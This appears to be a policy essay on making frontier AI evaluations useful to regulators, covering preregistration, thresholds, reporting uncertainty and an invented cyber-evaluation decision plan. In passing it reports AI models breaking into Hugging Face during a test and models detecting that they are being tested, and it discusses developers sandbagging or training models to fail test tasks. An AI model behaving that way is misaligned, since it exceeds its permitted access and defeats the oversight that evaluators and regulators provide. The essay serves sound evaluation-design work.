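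A panel can also describe the effects of each possible threshold. In the early 1980s, Canadian scientists wanted to recommend a single limit on acid rain, 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year, which they thought would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. Their American colleagues preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each level from 10 to 40 kilograms. According to Riordan, the Americans wanted policymakers to see that no level was simply safe. Their approach left politicians to decide how much damage was acceptable, but they lacked the data for it, and the talks broke down in 1982.

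Expert assessment takes time. Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. In October 2025 his team began publishing shorter updates between the main reports. Even a few months is slow when evaluation results can go out of date in about one month, as AISI's first results on Mythos Preview did. Panels are better suited to questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how well a written test predicts laboratory success.

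Seeking agreement can also make a panel too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC excluded possible rapid changes in polar ice flow from its projected range for sea-level rise, because it judged the published science too weak to support a number. It disclosed the omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have underestimated the danger. An AI panel could make the same mistake with loss of control, where the evidence is weakest and the possible harm is very large.

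## How could evaluations be designed to inform decisions better?

An evaluator can often report within weeks, long before a panel could finish, but the speed doesn't help if nobody has decided how the result will be used. Experienced testers have proposed several remedies. There is little direct evidence that these remedies improve decisions, so the case for each rests mostly on the failures it would have prevented.

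### Start from a decision and its deadline

Evaluators tend to choose tests that their peers already use, and Carro and colleagues warn that choosing tests this way may not produce the information decision-makers need. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, proposes that evaluators begin by asking what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague for this purpose, so evaluators could instead ask whether the model should go on general sale on June 15 or to vetted security firms first.

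The deadline then limits which tests evaluators can run. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. Like many developers, AISI planned to begin with the quick tests, though it didn't yet know how often they would miss a danger. If an official needs an answer in ten days, evaluators should explain at the start that there isn't time for an uplift study.

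The environmental panels offer some support for this approach. Governments used the ozone panels' answers to questions they had asked, and largely ignored a biodiversity assessment that answered questions they hadn't asked. But those cases differed in many other ways.

A test built around one decision can also miss dangers that no official has thought of. For example, nobody had asked whether OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face during a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) accepts that a specific assessment can be good at prompting action, but warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry. An evaluator could reserve perhaps a fifth of its time for open-ended probing not tied to any decision.

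### Kevin Wei's advice, and what it does to independence

Wei (2025), a fellow at RAND, presented *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* to an audience in Washington, using slides by his colleague Ella Guest. He advised evaluators to ask whether demonstrating a capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". Evaluators might therefore test a capability that isn't the most worrying on its own, but that connects to an official's existing concerns and to a tool the official already has, such as export controls.

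He describes a series of evaluation methods, from multiple-choice questions to uplift studies, each more realistic and more expensive than the last. He also assumes that a policymaker may have about a minute to read a one-page summary. A score alone is useless to such a reader, so the summary should connect it to a concrete account of how harm would happen, a risk threshold and an action the reader could take.

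Much of this is sensible, but it pushes evaluators towards advocacy. Someone who picks a capability to test because it will make officials act, and then tells them which action to take, is close to an issue advocate in Pielke's sense. Wei points out that RAND's evaluation centres are financially independent of industry. That independence protects them from pressure to reassure, but not from their own desire for officials to act.

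One safeguard is to ask in advance what a low score would change. If a high score would lead to export controls and a low score would lead to a more alarming test, the evaluator is looking for evidence to justify the controls. It also helps if the official chooses the question and the evaluator lists several possible responses, including doing nothing.

### Fix the threshold and the consequence before testing

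People who choose a threshold after seeing the score can, without realizing it, choose one that gives the answer they want. AISI aims in the long term to decide beforehand which results would count as above each capability threshold. Ten governments' AI institutes, including the British and American ones, also endorse preregistration, which means recording the method before collecting data. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), preregistration includes drafting the results report and getting it approved before the model arrives. Carro and colleagues (2026) offer a protocol called PREP-Eval for the same purpose.

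The best evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over those decades, but a fall from 57% to 8% suggests that researchers had previously had considerable freedom to choose outcomes that showed a benefit.

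Preregistering an evaluation's method binds only the evaluator. To bind the people who will use the results as well, a complete commitment would state in advance what they will do in response to each possible result, including an unclear one. The ten institutes' guidance doesn't cover this step because it excludes the interpretation of results.

Decision-makers understandably dislike committing to a rule before a test, because new information may arrive during the test and can make the rule look foolish. They could keep the right to depart from the rule if they publish the departure and the reason for it, and disclose whether they had already seen the score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule for researchers, who would have to present unregistered work as exploratory.

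### Compare the model with what attackers already have

Comparing a model with the internet alone made sense in 2023. By late 2026 anyone could download a model only months behind the best, so for many release decisions the natural comparison is with the best downloadable model. For an uplift study, AISI also has to decide how skilled the participants should be, how much time they get, whether they can use the internet and how to keep them trying hard.

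Measuring only the risk each model adds can let a large increase build up in small steps, a serious weakness that Wei compares to boiling a frog. For example, a regulator might restrict a model only if it raises attackers' success rate by more than 5 percentage points over the previous best. If five models in a row each add 4 points, none is restricted, but together they raise the success rate by 20 points. Each developer can also argue, correctly, that a rival's model is already nearly as dangerous. Evaluators can catch this buildup by also reporting how each model compares with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025. This requires keeping old models running and retesting them with modern methods, which takes money that might have gone into testing new ones.

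### Report effort and uncertainty

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends giving a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

The effort put into testing matters just as much. The ten institutes want evaluators to record every prompt and setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and whether the model's safeguards were on. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

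Evaluators should also tune their prompts on one set of tasks and measure the result on another, because tuning on the test itself will make the model look more capable than it is. As a rule of thumb, the institutes suggest keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final measurement. This is difficult when tasks are scarce. A benchmark of 41 tasks, like the one behind Kimi K3's cyber score, would have only about 8 to 12 left for the reported result.

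*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that it is often hard to tell what researchers actually did or what their findings justify. A busy minister won't read such details, so the summary should give the margin of error and one sentence on how much effort went into the evaluation, and put the rest in an appendix for critics.

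### Say whether the finding is about this model or the trend

The decision to release a model depends on what that model can do now, while a law that takes effect in 18 months has to suit what models will be able to do by then. Evaluators who publish a single score can confuse people making either decision. RAND tries to give policymakers an overview of the field by running many benchmarks on many models.

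Measuring a trend requires the same tasks and similar elicitation over time, because otherwise scores may rise only because the testers have improved. Extrapolating from a trend can also mislead, since a skill can appear suddenly or level off. The evaluator could report the current result and the forecast separately, with a confidence level for each. For example, a report could express high confidence that this model can't complete an attack and low confidence that the next one won't be able to.

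### Separate findings from recommendations, and publish dull results

Leicht wanted somebody to attach a recommendation to each result. The evaluator often understands the result best, so barring it from making recommendations would waste its knowledge. But readers should be able to accept the measurement and reject the advice. This is easier if the two are on separate pages, signed by different people where possible. A small evaluator may not have enough staff for separate signatories.

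Null results, in which testers look for an effect and don't find one, need safeguards against going unreported because they attract little attention. Suppose 20 teams each test for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, one team will get a false alarm. If only that team publishes, officials will see its alarming study but none of the null results. A company may have the opposite incentive and withhold an alarming result. Publishing a list of planned tests takes little effort and would expose both kinds of omission, as long as the evaluator later accounts for every test on the list.

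### What the Delphi study settled

Many of these practices now have support across the field. An initiative called Evals-Consensus published its procedure and then ran a Delphi study with people from government, universities, industry and evaluation organisations. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. David Manheim, the initiative's head of methodology, discusses the project in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

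The experts worked from a systematic review of evaluation practices in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Two reviewers took part in each step of the review. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that the review may under-represent newer or marginal views because it favoured highly cited work. Evals-Consensus published its guidance in June 2026, after the Delphi rounds and a public consultation, according to the newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement supporting it.

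That is good evidence that people with different interests can accept the same general practices, but much weaker evidence that the practices work. Experts can agree on a mistake, and signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to delaying a product. Consensus methods also tend to favour recommendations that nobody strongly opposes.

The harder disagreements are about details. The government institutes agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as bare models, but the AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that the institutes hadn't agreed on how to do this. They also haven't settled how many test questions to keep secret, or which good practices an evaluator with little money may skip. ISED likes standard report templates because they make results comparable, but worries that rigid ones would encourage gaming. A regulator who has to compare twenty companies will probably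 want a stricter template than an evaluator running an unusual test would.

### An invented cyber evaluation

Suppose a regulator has to decide by June 1 whether a company may put a new model on general sale on June 15. The alternative is to limit it to vetted security firms for the first 60 days so they can use it to find and repair weaknesses. An outside evaluator gets the model on May 3 and must report by May 28, which gives it 20 business days.

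The regulator first works out a threshold. Its advisers estimate that criminals would get past the model's safeguards and use it in about 400 attacks a year on mid-sized companies, and that each successful attack would do $5 million of damage. If the model raises the success rate of these attacks by *d*, then 60 days of general sale would add:

400 × (60 ÷ 365) × *d* × $5 million ≈ $329 million × *d*

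Restricting the model for 60 days would cost the company and its customers about $33 million. The two amounts are equal when *d* is 0.10, so the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points over the best model that criminals can already download.

The evaluator uses software to generate simulated company networks with active monitoring. It tunes its prompts and tools on 40 of them and keeps 300 for the final test. Each attempt takes ten hours and 20 can run at once, so 300 attempts take just over six days. The downloadable model already exists, so the evaluator tests it in April. The model gains control of 15 of the 300 networks, or 5%.

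Why 300? If the new model succeeds 15% of the time, exactly at the threshold, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two models is roughly:

1.96 × √[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ *n*]

With 50 networks, the margin is 11.6 points, which is wider than the threshold itself. With 300 it is 4.7 points. Before the new model arrives, the regulator publishes what it will do:

| Networks taken over, out of 300 | Meaning | Action |
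|---|---|---|
| 32 or fewer | Rise is below 10 points | General sale on June 15 |
| 33 to 60 | Inconclusive | 600 more attempts with each model by June 14; if still inconclusive, vetted firms only for 60 days |
| 61 or more | Rise is above 10 points | Vetted firms only for 60 days |

This plan will reliably detect a large rise but not a moderate one. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fall in the bottom row about 97% of the time. A model with a true rate of 20% would fall there slightly less than half the time, and its result would otherwise almost always be inconclusive.

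The new model takes over 51 networks. The evaluator's one-page report reads:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Decision | General sale on June 15, or vetted firms only for 60 days |
| Finding | New model took over 51 of 300 networks (17%); best downloadable model took over 15 (5%) |
| Added success | 12 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 17; the threshold is 10 |
| Result | Inconclusive |
| Action already agreed | 600 more attempts with each model by June 14 |
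| Effort | Eight days of tuning on separate networks, with safeguards off; the last two days brought no improvement |
| Model or trend | This model only |
| Not tested | Human defenders; how well the safeguards work |
| Interests | The company pays the evaluator nothing |

### The same score without the commitments

Without a plan, people could describe this result in several accurate ways. The company could announce that its model failed to take over 83% of networks, and that there was no conclusive evidence of a rise above 10 points. A campaign group could reply that the model was more than three times as successful as anything criminals could download. A minister who wanted the launch to go ahead could call for further research without setting a date for that research.

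The regulator would have as much freedom as the campaigners if it chose its threshold after seeing the score. A threshold of 5 points would make the model clearly too dangerous for general sale, and one of 20 would make it clearly acceptable.

The decision still depends on judgement, even with the commitments. If criminals would make 800 attacks a year instead of 400, the break-even point would fall to 5 points, and the same 51 successes would require an immediate restriction. But critics can see the estimate of 400 and dispute it before anyone knows which side it will favour.

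An unclear result is also less alarming when the threshold is set by comparing costs. If the true rise is 12 points, wrongly allowing general sale costs only about $6 million more than restricting the model. If the true rise is 30 points, the same mistake costs about $66 million, but this test would almost certainly detect a rise that large. The regulator could reasonably skip the extra attempts and act on the best estimate, but in this example it waits because the attempts are cheap and can be finished before the launch date.

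### Secrecy and gaming

The simulated networks would have to stay secret, for much the same reasons as the NSA's benchmark. ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. Evaluators who withhold a dataset can still describe how they built and checked it, and publish some artificial examples.

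A secret threshold is harder to trust because an agency could move it without anyone noticing. To make changes detectable, the agency could publish a cryptographic hash of its plan before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small edit to the document changes it. Cleared inspectors could later check the plan against the hash without revealing the plan's contents to the public. The hash wouldn't show that the threshold was a good one.

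Developers may also try to keep scores just under a known threshold, by testing half-heartedly or by training a model to fail the specific test tasks. The invented plan makes this difficult, because a score just under the threshold would be treated as inconclusive and lead to more tests. An outside evaluator that does its own elicitation and draws new tasks each time makes it harder still.

Tools already exist for keeping test questions private from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". However, *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports a study of 60 benchmarks which found that half no longer separated the best models, and that private questions gave no reliable protection against this. Because models can improve until a test no longer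 separates them, even without cheating, a fixed evaluation plan needs an expiry date.

### When nobody has to act

The regulator in the example could enforce its plan. Under a voluntary scheme, the company could read the same report and start general sales on June 15.

The plan would still do some good, because a company that publicly accepted the table of actions and then didn't follow it would be breaking a specific promise, and journalists and customers could easily see that. In California, the company might also be violating SB 53. Companies would probably respond by promising less.

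Laws can fill part of this gap. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires AI developers to undergo outside audits. But stopping the launch in the example would have taken a requirement to act on the auditor's findings, not just to undergo an audit.

The answer to INESIA's question about which results would change the next step can therefore be "none". If the company would release the model whatever the result, and no official could stop it, an evaluator that wants to influence the release should probably decline the work. It could use the same month to run a test for hospitals or water companies, which can repair their own systems without the developer's permission.
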